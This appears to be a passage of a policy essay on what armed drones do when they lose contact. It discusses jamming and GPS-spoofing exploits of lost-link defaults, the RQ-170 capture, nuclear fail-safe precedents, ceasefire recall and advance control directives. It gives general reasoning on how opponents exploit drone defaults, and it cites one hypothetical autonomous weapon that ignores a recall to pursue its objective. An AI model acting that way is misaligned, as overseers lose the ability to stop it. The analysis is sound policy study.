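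Waiting would also have been dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the battery's crew. If the two crews' lives count equally, firing makes sense once the object is more likely than not to be a missile. That likelihood depends on what else is flying. With many coalition aircraft returning and few Iraqi missiles in the air, an object that fit a broad description of a missile could still be more likely to be a friendly aircraft.

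The battery could not easily have known this, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, the inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Poor communications may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form, was working, but the Tornado did not respond to it, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If that failure disabled both modes on the aircraft, loading the Mode 1 codes would not have saved it, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

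It named eight such factors, including the aircraft's faulty IFF and its route past the Patriot batteries. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement", but that no single cause was to blame. Poor communications alone therefore do not explain the deaths. The case also differs from a drone's lost link because the battery still had some contact with headquarters and people decided to fire. They had the authority to hold fire, but with little outside information and a minute to think, they applied the rule they had.

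Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that Patriot operators had physical access to their equipment in 2003 and could disable it after a mistake. A remote software switch works only while the communications link is up. Scharre measures a system's potential for damage by how much it could do before a person corrects it. A one-way drone with a single warhead can make only one wrong attack, but a weapon with several could repeat the mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

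## How an opponent can use a known default

A lost-link default starts when messages stop arriving, so anyone who can block them can trigger it. An opponent who knows the default can make a drone turn round, circle or abandon its mission without breaking into its software. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking" and gives an example from finance. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market through high-frequency trading algorithms. A US regulator held him partly responsible for the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes, although researchers dispute the causes.

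Armed forces have expected attacks on their communications links for years. The News Tribune quoted what appears to be an April 2011 report by the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, which called these links a "primary target of the adversary".

### What the opponent gains

A drone that returns home when jammed leaves the fight for much longer than the jamming lasts. Suppose a reusable drone cruising at 110 km/h turns back just short of a target 200 kilometres away. By the time it gets home, it has wasted more than three and a half hours of flying, even if the jammer ran for only a minute. The operator can turn it round once contact resumes, but it may no longer have enough fuel to complete the mission. Its track also leads towards the people who launched it. If every drone from a unit flies home the same way, a gun crew can wait along the route.

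A drone that circles when it loses contact stays in one small area, and the opponent picks that area by choosing where to jam. If the drone has fuel to circle for 90 minutes, the opponent has up to 90 minutes to bring up a gun or an interceptor. The opponent can also keep jamming until the drone has to leave or land.

If a drone aborts by default when it loses contact, an opponent can protect the target by blocking the link for long enough, without having to find the drone. If the drone is a one-way model that can't land safely, the attacker also loses the weapon.

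A drone that continues its attack after losing contact is harder for an opponent to exploit, because jamming doesn't stop the attack. But jamming does prevent the operator from cancelling it. An opponent could drive a vehicle away, leave a decoy in its place and then cut the link, so that the drone wastes its warhead. An opponent could also cut the link when civilians come close to the target, and then publicise their deaths.

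### A worked example

Suppose a strike on a valid target is worth 10 to the attacker, a strike under an order that has become invalid is worth −40, and not striking is worth 0. An operator with a working link cancels every invalid strike, so the default matters only when the opponent jams the link.

| Orders that become invalid | Default | Average result, link working | Average result, link jammed |
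|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Abort | 9 | 0 |
| 10% | Continue | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | Abort | 7 | 0 |
| 30% | Continue | 7 | −5 |

In the second row, for example, nine in ten orders stay valid and earn 10 each, for an average of 9 per order. Under jamming, the drone also carries out the one in ten that is no longer valid, which lowers the average by 4.

If p is the share of orders that become invalid, continuing under jamming gives

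10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

This is zero when p is 20%, so continuing is better than aborting only when p is below 20%. This threshold matches the expiry formula's minimum 80% chance that the instruction is still valid, which applies when a wrong attack loses four times what a right one gains.

The default also affects whether the opponent jams. At 10%, jamming makes the attacker lose 9 per order if drones abort but only 4 if they continue. Suppose the opponent loses the equivalent of 6 for each drone it jams, because jamming disrupts its own radios and reveals the jammer's location. If the opponent gains whatever the attacker loses, it will jam drones set to abort and leave the others alone. The drones set to continue would then keep their links, and their operators could cancel the invalid attacks.

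Drones that continue their mission when jammed may stay under human control for longer, because an opponent gains less by jamming them. But this holds only when few orders become invalid. When 30% do, the attacker loses 7 from jamming if its drones abort and 12 if they continue, so the continue default gives the opponent more reason to jam.

The argument also assumes that the opponent gains whatever the attacker loses. If an invalid strike would kill the opponent's civilians, the opponent has even less reason to jam, but the default then discourages jamming by putting those civilians in danger. If friendly troops have captured the crossroads, the opponent has a strong reason to jam. One jammer can block many drones at once, so the cost per drone may be far below 6.

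A well-informed opponent can do the same damage with less jamming. If drones continue with their last order when they lose contact, jamming one whose order is still valid does not help the opponent. The opponent needs to jam only the 10% whose orders have become invalid, and the attacker's average still falls to 5. The opponent will often know which orders are invalid before the attacker does, because it knows where its own vehicles have gone.

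### The drone that Iran captured

The best-known claim that an opponent exploited a lost-link default concerns the RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth surveillance drone. Operators lost contact with one during a CIA mission on 29 November 2011. Iran first said it had shot the drone down, then showed it on television almost intact.

An Iranian engineer working on the captured aircraft gave a different explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications to "force the bird into autopilot" and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. The landing site and the base were at almost the same altitude, and he blamed the difference of a few metres for the damage to the drone's underside. The newspaper did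 not name him, for his safety.

US officials and industry sources said the drone had probably malfunctioned. According to Dawn (2011), one reason was that it was programmed to fly back to base if it lost its link, and it had not done so. They also thought Iran was unlikely to have jammed its heavily encrypted satellite link. The CIA then spent ten weeks reviewing the loss. A congressional official familiar with the review said in Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone* that the cause was a US technical problem, "not the result of Iranian interference or jamming". A former intelligence official said that one of the drone's three main data streams had probably started sending bad information to its operator. This may have led the operator to land the drone by mistake. Investigators could not reproduce the fault. The US Air Force also denied Iran's claim and said it knew the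 cause, according to SecurityWeek.

The drone's failure to return is weak evidence for a malfunction, because a drone with a false position would also have tried to fly home and failed to arrive.

A better objection to the Iranian account is that the RQ-170's lost-link procedure may not have included a landing. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) argued that the drone was set to orbit until the link returned, because wind and traffic made an automatic landing at base too uncertain. The report that it would fly back to base could also be true, since it could have flown there first and then circled. If the procedure was to orbit, false positions might have drawn the drone into Iran, but they would not have made it land.

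Researchers at the University of Texas tested part of the Iranian claim in June 2012. At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, they sent counterfeit satellite-navigation signals from about 600 metres away to a small helicopter drone hovering at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The signals made the drone's software calculate that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards. Todd Humphreys, who led the team, told a US House of Representatives hearing the next month that a safety pilot took over when the drone was about 10 feet above the ground. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing could take over a drone.

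The test drone used unencrypted civilian signals, whereas the RQ-170 should have used encrypted military ones. In *Drone Hack*, their account of the test, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) wrote that military signals would be incredibly difficult to spoof and called the Iranian claims "highly questionable". They claimed only short-term control of the helicopter, and noted that precise control is much harder than causing a crash. In a statement for the House hearing, the drone industry said that the target was hovering at low altitude with minimal protection, and that the Department of Defense had required anti-spoofing receivers on all newly acquired drones since October 2006.

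The test also did not include a lost-link default. The helicopter was hovering on its operator's orders, so the researchers did not have to cut its link or predict what it would do next. They mentioned a conjecture that the RQ-170 might have switched to civilian signals when it lost the military ones. That would have been a second default that an opponent could trigger by jamming.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* reported that none of the technical steps was impossible, but that US experts doubted Iran could carry them out. The US account of a malfunction is more likely, because the Iranian account requires several difficult steps to have succeeded in a row, including a landing that the drone may not have been programmed to make. But both accounts rely heavily on unnamed people with an interest in the answer, and neither government has published evidence that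 would settle it. If the US account is right, nobody exploited a default, and the loss of the RQ-170 belongs with the other crashes in which a lost link was an early sign of a fault.

### The protected-area objection

If weapons stand down whenever they lose contact, an opponent can protect any target by jamming the area around it. A jammer that blocks links out to 5 kilometres would protect about 79 square kilometres. Ten jammers placed 10 kilometres apart would cover about 100 kilometres of supply road. Armies want weapons that avoid this problem, and the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists the ability to work with degraded communications among the main military advantages of autonomous weapons.

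In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose permissions as soon as the evidence supporting them fails. He accepts that an opponent who knows this might jam continuously to create a sanctuary, but says this is no reason to leave the weapon's permissions unchanged. Keeping full authority when the evidence is degraded does not defeat the jamming, he writes, but "converts uncertainty into permission".

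The reply is right that continuing does not restore the missing information. When 30% of orders become invalid, a drone that attacks anyway does more harm than good, however much of a problem the protected area is. But at 10%, attacking is still worth 5 on average. Commanders always act on incomplete information, so they need to know how high the share of invalid orders can get before attacking does more harm than good.

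The risk also depends on what the jamming has degraded. Oktenli's example is a loitering weapon that loses its datalink while its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. If a drone loses only its datalink, its operator can no longer cancel the attack, but the drone may still have evidence as good as before that its target is a tank.

His proposal allows for this better than his slogan. He wants a weapon to lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, track the target, relay data or go home. It could keep attacking some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but would need new confirmation from outside to attack others.

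Letting the drone track the target and wait makes the jammer less effective. Suppose the link has a 50% chance of returning before the drone runs out of fuel. If the operator then cancels any invalid attack, and no more orders become invalid during the wait, the expected value of waiting is half the value with a working link.

| Orders that become invalid | Abort | Wait for the link | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
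| 10% | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 30% | 0 | 3.5 | −5 |

Continuing immediately is better than waiting only if fewer than about 11% of orders become invalid, compared with 20% when the alternative was to abort. Waiting is less beneficial if the target drives off or the opponent shoots down the drone while it waits. A one-way drone in its final dive cannot wait.

Oktenli therefore answers the objection only in part. Under his scheme, a tank that several sensors can identify would lose its protection. A truck on a road shared with civilians would keep it for as long as the jamming lasted, because its attacker would need outside confirmation. The attacker can reduce that protection by using drones on fibre-optic cables or by attacking the jammer, whose transmissions help confirm where it is and that it is still working. The attacker would still have to leave unchecked trucks alone, and in the 30% case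 that is worth accepting.

Oktenli also warns that an opponent may prefer short bursts of interference, which can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. These bursts could make a weapon repeatedly lose and regain permission to attack, so it also needs a strict rule for regaining it.

### Secret, varied or random defaults

Opponents can work out a default that armed forces try to keep secret. An opponent who jams three drones of the same model and sees all three circle can guess that a fourth will too. Opponents can learn more from captured drones. The Iranian engineer said his colleagues had developed their technique partly by studying US drones that had come down earlier. A default might stay secret for years on a rare surveillance aircraft, but probably not on a drone that an army uses by the thousand.

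Secrecy also keeps information from people who need it. Air traffic controllers have to know where a silent drone is going, and friendly gunners have to recognise it when it flies home. Lawyers and testers need to know under what conditions it will attack. According to Scharre, rivals are also unlikely to share their algorithms with each other, which makes unexpected interactions between their systems more likely. He notes that a stock exchange can halt trading when this happens, but nobody can pause a war.

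Scharre says that controlling an autonomous system involves predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else. Once the link drops, the operator can't correct the drone, so prediction is the only control left. A default that surprises the opponent is therefore useful only if the operator can still predict it.

Computer security offers a partial solution. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles was that a system should stay secure even if attackers know its design, by relying on keys that are easy to protect and change. A drone's users could likewise assume that the opponent knows it will fly home, and keep only the return point, route and timeout secret, changing them for every flight.

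Orders stay valid for different lengths of time, which is a stronger reason to vary the default by mission than surprising an opponent. An order to attack a bunker, for example, stays valid far longer than one to attack a parked truck. But each variation adds a setting that a crew can get wrong. The crew of the Reaper that crashed in 2017 expected it to fly one plan when a different one was loaded, and neither plan was designed to confuse an opponent.

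Random choice works best for routes. If a drone always flies home the same way, an opponent with one gun knows where to put it. If the drone has four equally likely routes, the gun is in the right place only a quarter of the time. The crew should pick the route at random before take-off and write it down, so that they and the air traffic controllers know which one the drone will take. If the drone's software picked the route after losing contact, controllers would have to keep all four routes clear.

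Choosing at random between attacking and aborting makes much less sense. In the worked example, a drone that continues its attack half the time when jammed averages 2.5 if 10% of orders become invalid, worse than always continuing, and −2.5 if 30% do, worse than always aborting. Randomising could help only if it discouraged jamming, and in the example a fixed continue default does that at least as well. Randomising would also leave a commander unable to say before launch whether the weapon would attack if it lost contact.

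## Recall, ceasefires and the nuclear precedents

A commander can't stop a drone that has lost contact, even knowing exactly what it will do. This matters most when governments agree to stop fighting. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that leaders may be unable to recall such machines. Attacks could then continue after a ceasefire or wreck the talks leading to one.

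The paper compares this with the Battle of New Orleans. British and American troops fought it in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Ghent had signed a peace treaty, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. The negotiators had foreseen the same problem at sea, so the treaty required each side to return ships captured after a deadline, which ranged from 12 days after ratification off North America to 120 days in the most distant waters.

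Deadlines would also work for drones with short flights. Ukraine uses an average of about 109 Hornets a day. If each flight lasts two hours and crews launch evenly round the clock, about nine are in the air at once. Suppose a third of these are out of contact and set to continue. A ceasefire at noon would leave about three drones still attacking, but all of them would have struck or crashed by 14:00. If the army stopped launching at 10:00, none would still be attacking at noon. Deadlines are much harder to apply to a sea mine or an underwater drone that can wait for months.

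The other side also has to interpret a late attack. It may not know, CNAS notes, whether a machine's behaviour reflects a leader's decision. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its opponent is acting in bad faith, and assumes that a bad-faith opponent would certainly attack both before and after 14:00. With three leftover drones on average, an honest opponent has about a 95% chance of making at least one late attack before 14:00, so an attack at 13:00 raises the suspicion only from 10% to about 10.5%. If an honest opponent has just a 2% chance of attacking by accident after 14:00, an attack after that time raises the suspicion from 10% to about 85%.

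Late attacks are easier to interpret if both sides know how long the drones can fly. But this also gives a dishonest government two hours in which it can attack and blame old orders.

The cases so far involve machines that would obey a recall if they received it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical unit that receives a recall as a crisis eases but ignores it, because the recall conflicts with its objective to "defend at all costs". This scenario applies more to software that has learned to pursue a goal than to an autopilot that follows waypoints. To prevent it, designers would have to rank a valid recall above every task and test that the software obeys it.

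### Bombers that turned back without an order

Nuclear planners faced a similar problem in the 1950s. The US Air Force wanted its bombers to take off at the first warning of a Soviet attack, before anyone could be sure the warning was real. The head of the Air Force explained his solution in a top-secret 1958 memo, which the US State Department has reproduced as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*.

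Before take-off, crews learned of a point on their route where they had to turn back unless they had received the "go" word. The Air Force called this "Fail Safe" and later "positive control", because an attack needed a positive order. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the point changed with every mission. Crews ordered to continue still had to check the order with their base and complete several other cross-checks.

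In tests, the "go word", which ordered crews to attack, reached 95% of the aircraft. At that rate, five of 100 bombers in the air would not hear from their headquarters. Under positive control, crews turn back unless they are told to attack, so those five would go home even if the president had ordered an attack. If the crews had orders to attack unless recalled, the same five would miss the recall after a false alarm and bomb the Soviet Union.

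The memo was meant to win support for launching the bombers early, and it claimed that this could be done "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. That was too optimistic, because Soviet commanders could have mistaken the launch for an attack, and armed bombers can crash. B-52s on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, contaminating the ground with plutonium. The 95% figure came from peacetime tests, but in a war the Soviet Union would have been attacking the transmitters.

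The memo added that missiles could not be turned back, so the Air Force would not want to launch them on a doubtful warning. Bombers remained on alert until the stand-down of 28 September 1991, described in Strategic Air Command's *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991). No crew attacked by mistake in those years, but nobody sent a real go order either, so the long record covers only the part of the rule that holds bombers back.

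### Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that a US strike would kill their leaders before they could order retaliation. Perimeter was their answer. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says that people still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, it worked in three steps:

1. The system detected signs of a nuclear attack.
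2. It notified the General Staff and waited for a response.
3. If none came, it passed launch authority to local commanders and fired communication rockets that carried the order to attack.

Silence alone was therefore not enough. The published accounts are less clear about whether anyone could still refuse at the end. If local commanders received authority, they could decide not to use it, but if they received an order, the last real decision came earlier, when somebody put the system into service. The evidence includes interviews that two Soviet insiders, General Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, gave in the early 1990s.

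Requiring two signals guards against a fault in one of them, but the two must not be able to fail for the same reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that on any given day there is a one in 1,000 chance of a false detection and the same chance that the General Staff fails to respond. If the two are independent, both happen on the same day once in a million days. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance each day that a single event, such as an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow, causes both, the combined risk is about 100 times higher.

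In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming US missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

There is still a case for Perimeter, because a leader who trusts it to retaliate can wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This fits Horowitz's wider argument that states take fewer risks with automation when they are confident they can strike back. The benefit depends on the leader actually waiting, and Perimeter could deter only an opponent who knew about it.

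### The letters of last resort

In the United Kingdom, the prime minister makes the decision in advance and will probably be dead when it takes effect. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and the letters stay in a safe on board. A commander opens the letter only after a series of checks indicates that the British government no longer exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

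The letter may tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his or her own judgement or to place the submarine under an ally's command. When contact is lost, the commander defaults to this last instruction, which conveys the prime minister's purpose and may be several years old.

Former officials have described the procedure, but the government has never published any of the letters, and it destroys them unread when a prime minister leaves office. An opponent can't know what the current letters say, which probably preserves much of the deterrent even if a prime minister has privately decided against retaliation.

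### Why silence meant different things

| Design | What silence leads to | Who decides on an attack | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers | Crews turn back | The president, through a coded order | A declassified memo, test results and decades of alert |
| Perimeter | Launch authority passes down, if there are also signs of a nuclear attack | Local commanders or the system itself, depending on the account | Interviews and disputed descriptions |
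| British letters | The commander opens the letter, after checks | The prime minister in advance, or the commander if the letter says so | Descriptions of the procedure but no published letter |

Positive control guards against an attack that nobody ordered. But the bombers also go home if an enemy jams the go order or kills everyone entitled to give it. The designers of Perimeter and the letters treated silence as possible evidence of an attack, because if silence always meant stop, an enemy could escape retaliation by destroying the government.

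That reasoning works only if silence is rare. If a submarine commander can find no trace of the British government on any channel, the few likely causes are all terrible. A front-line drone can lose its link on every flight because of a hill, a jammer or a steep dive, and none of these is a reason to attack. An army may have other reasons to let the drone continue, such as having already checked the target, but Perimeter and the letters do not justify it.

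The go order is easier to adapt for drones. A drone on a 200-kilometre flight could turn back 20 kilometres from its target, about 11 minutes from impact at 110 km/h, unless it received a confirmation. It could check a coded order at least as reliably as a tired crew, but a person might notice that the order made no sense and the drone would not. A one-way drone would also need somewhere safe to come down.

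Cancelling unconfirmed attacks also made more sense for nuclear bombers than it would near a front line. The Air Force could accept losing 5% of an attack because a single unauthorised bomb might have started a nuclear war. If jamming near the front lets only 40% of confirmations through, an army would lose 60% of its attacks to avoid far less serious mistakes. The rule suits long-range strikes in a crisis, when one wrong attack could widen the war, much better than daily attacks on trucks. It also can't help during a five-second dive, whereas bomber crews flew for hours before reaching the point where they had to turn back without confirmation.

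Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone also known as Status-6, would be hard to contact after launch. A paper on AI and nuclear war from RAND, a US research institute, put its speed at perhaps 100 km/h and noted that it would need some autonomy because radio contact is difficult under water. At that speed, it would take about 60 hours to cover 6,000 kilometres. A war could end while the weapon was still two days from a city, and its owner might be unable to reach it. Horowitz reports doubts about whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

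### What wargames have found

People often warn that fast machines could start "flash wars", as CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes, but there is little evidence to test these warnings. Horowitz thinks it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability. Researchers have therefore used wargames, in which people play governments in an invented crisis.

RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It set China against the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to the report's summary, the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve.

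Speed looks less important in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account of the game. On the advice of an AI system, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the US players did not understand why. When that failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets. Misunderstanding played a large part in the escalation, as did the belief that destroying an uncrewed machine was a minor step.

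RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when humans make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and humans are in the line of fire. In the game, the United States and Japan broadly fitted the first description and China fitted the second. Because there was only one side of each kind, the game could not separate the effect of the human-machine mix from that of the players' aims and temperaments. The more cautious arrangement also had a drawback, since it left the initiative to China.

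The game provides little direct evidence about lost links. The closest example was a US cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its central AI decision-support system. The attack had limited effect because the carrier was not very modern and did not depend much on the system. A better test would run the same crisis many times with two groups of players, one with weapons that stand down when they lose contact and the other with weapons that continue.

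CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, later used a tabletop exercise to test possible remedies. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a crisis six years in the future, in which a US carrier group supports the Philippines in the South China Sea while both superpowers deploy large uncrewed forces. The options ranged from a US statement of good practice to extensive negotiations with China. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected them, or accepted them and then broke them.

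That conclusion is informed opinion rather than a measured effect. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, devised the options, convened the exercise and wrote up the results. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes what appears to be the same event from the viewpoint of a funder who attended. The participants, who came from AI companies, governments, armed forces and universities, had a good range of expertise, but the real Chinese government might have reacted quite differently.

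### Agreements between states

Governments have some experience with rules for avoiding accidental wars. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and set up regular consultations. According to CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies, although Soviet warships still rammed US ships in the 1980s.

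The old rules do not fully cover uncrewed craft. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on a US Reaper over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then hit it, and the drone was lost. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) says that this would have broken the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which governments would share information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning. After a ceasefire, one side could use a similar channel to warn the other about drones it cannot reach and say when they will run out of fuel. The warning would be most convincing if it came before any of them attacked.

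CNAS also recommends that uncrewed machines have a signal to show that their operators have lost control of them. Ships and aircraft nearby could then keep clear and treat odd behaviour as a fault. This would work in peacetime, when many drones already broadcast their position. In a war, the signal would help enemy gunners find the drone, and a government could switch it on to disguise a deliberate attack.

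Governments could go further and agree on a shared recall signal that makes weapons on both sides stand down. An opponent might try to send it in the middle of a battle. To prevent this, each government could digitally sign its own recall with a secret key, and its weapons would carry a matching public key that can check a signature but not create one. The opponent could then repeat the message from its own transmitters, which may be much closer to the drones, but could not forge it. The message would also need a date, so that nobody could reuse it in a later war. A drone with no receiver would still carry on, and a stolen secret key would let the opponent ground a whole fleet.

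A simpler measure is for each government to declare what its machines will do when they lose contact. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give little away by declaring safe behaviour, because it would probably program its machines that way anyway. This argument is convincing for peacetime patrols but less so for attacks, because an opponent who knows the default can exploit it. Governments could limit their declarations to peacetime and crises, and keep their wartime settings secret.

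Outsiders can't easily check such a declaration. According to CNAS, other states can verify things such as an uncrewed machine's position, movements, markings, radio broadcasts and sometimes its visible weapons, but the rules of engagement in its software are hard to verify, as is whether it is under remote control. Few armed forces would show a rival code that reveals how to defeat their weapons, and an inspector who did read it would know only what was loaded that day. An update might take minutes. A demonstration flight, in which a drone loses its link and turns home, likewise shows only how the drone behaves with the software loaded that day.

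Agreements are therefore easier to enforce if they cover what radar or observers can see. Both sides can monitor a rule such as "no armed drones within 20 kilometres of the ceasefire line after noon", however the drones are programmed. CNAS similarly suggests exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems. Its proposed ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles departs from its own advice, because it lists the presence of such weapons among the things that are hard to verify. The ban may still be worthwhile as a public commitment, but neither side could be sure that the other was keeping it.

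Past agreements have restrained behaviour without preventing conflict. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed there in 2020, they fought mostly with fists and clubs. Soldiers still died, but CNAS thinks firearms might have killed more.

China may also resist inspections. CNAS reports that China tends to see trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments tend to see verification as a way to build trust. CNAS's most ambitious package would let either side, at any time, exempt its uncrewed systems from every rule except the nuclear ban. That makes the rules easier to accept but weakest in a serious crisis. But if a government announced an exemption, its rival would have less reason to mistake what followed for an accident.

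## Instructions designed to outlast the link

Before launch, crews have to set what a drone will do if it loses contact. If the default is simply to follow the last instruction, they load only the task, and the drone continues until it finishes or runs out of fuel. The main alternative is to include instructions for the period without contact. These limit where the drone may act, for how long and against what, list the conditions under which it must stop, and specify a final action.

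For the drone sent to the military vehicle at the crossroads, the order might look like this:

| Part of the order | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Area | Attack only within 300 metres of the crossroads |
| Time limit | Attack only within 4.5 minutes of the operator's last confirmation |
| Target | The vehicle the operator marked, with no substitutes |
| Abort conditions | A person or another vehicle within 50 metres, a poor match with the stored image, or an uncertain position |
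| Final action | Fly to an empty field chosen before launch and land with the warhead unarmed |

The area limit keeps the drone from following the vehicle into a village, and the ban on substitutes keeps it from picking its own target once nobody is watching. The order also needs priorities, because breaking off late in a dive can do more harm than carrying on. The software should therefore check every condition at the last point where the drone can break off safely, and ignore the time limit after that. A drone without enough fuel to reach the field needs a second place to land.

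An expiry time works only if an opponent can't reset the clock behind it. Satellite navigation signals also carry the time, so an opponent who fakes them could make an old order look fresh. An ordinary quartz clock on board drifts by only a second or two a day, which is accurate enough to time an order that lasts minutes. If the flight computer restarts in mid-air and loses its count, it should treat the order as expired. Heartbeat signals shouldn't renew the order, because a ground station can send them with nobody at the controls.

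The next table shows the value of an expiry time. It assumes, as before, that a correct strike scores 10, a wrong one scores −40, and orders stay valid for 20 minutes on average. Together, these assumptions give the 4.5-minute limit. The operator watches the target until the link drops, and the drone then either flies straight on or aborts.

| When the link drops | Abort | Continue | Continue until expiry |
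|---|---|---|---|
| At a random moment in the last 60 minutes before impact | 0 | −24.2 | 0.4 |
| At a random moment in the last 5 minutes before impact | 0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Aborting is nearly as good as the expiring order when links can drop at any time, and continuing is nearly as good when they drop late. The expiring order does well in both cases, so the commander doesn't have to guess when the link will fail, but must still estimate how long the order will stay valid. If orders actually stay valid for an average of 5 minutes, the result with the same 4.5-minute limit falls from 4.3 to −6.2, and aborting would have been better.

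### Advance control directives

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposed a formal version of such orders, which she calls advance control directives. She modelled them on advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Doctors and lawyers developed those in the 1970s, mainly so that people near death could refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation. Devitt wants commanders to give similar instructions in advance to a machine that will be out of contact, or that will act too fast or too slowly for a person to supervise.

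She also borrows medicine's process for preparing care directives. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with doctors than if it rests on one conversation. A commander would likewise work through possible situations beforehand with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. Simulations would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, so the commander could follow a two-week underwater patrol in an afternoon.

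Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for a directive and leaves the details to each country:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the laws and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk
- who answers for the functions the manufacturer designed and for the behaviour the commander authorised
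- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- what the machine must record for later review.

Neither an expiry time nor a final action has its own entry, although the mission limits could include both.

While out of contact, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the conditions and scenarios in the directive, then carry out the response the commander authorised for that situation. If it lost fuel unexpectedly, for example, it would choose among the options still within range. It would keep a record and hand it over when contact resumed.

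Responsibility would stay with the commander who signed. Devitt's conditions are that the commander decided freely, understood the likely consequences and was capable of the job. If staff supplied only the facts that suited their plan, the commander did not decide freely and can't bear full moral responsibility for the decision. She also considers whether the whole planning team should share responsibility. She compares this with self-driving cars, where Australia was considering making the software company liable for accidents while the autopilot is engaged. She rejects that model for war because force serves political ends, and other countries must be able to trace it to particular people. More senior commanders would have to understand the main points of each directive and accept ultimate responsibility.

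This arrangement does more to establish who is responsible for a bad strike than to prevent one. It may still prevent some, since officers who expect to be held responsible for every line of their orders will probably write narrower ones.

Devitt herself raises the most awkward objection, which is that there is a lot of evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that machines don't change their minds about what they agreed to, as patients do. That removes one source of failure, but a directive can also fail because the illness takes a course nobody discussed, and a machine's strict adherence to its orders does not help with that.

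The analogy also has a moral gap, because patients consent to what will happen to their own bodies, while a commander's directive mostly affects other people, who have not consented. Devitt answers a narrower objection, that commanders take no risk themselves, by noting that they risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Those risks are real and give commanders a reason to be careful, but they don't replace the consent that gives a care directive its authority.

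Devitt argues that if a country considers an autonomous weapon justified, it should have to write down why and within what limits. She does not argue for any particular weapon. She uses Australia's weapons controls as a case study, but Australia has not committed to the idea.

### Commander's intent for machines

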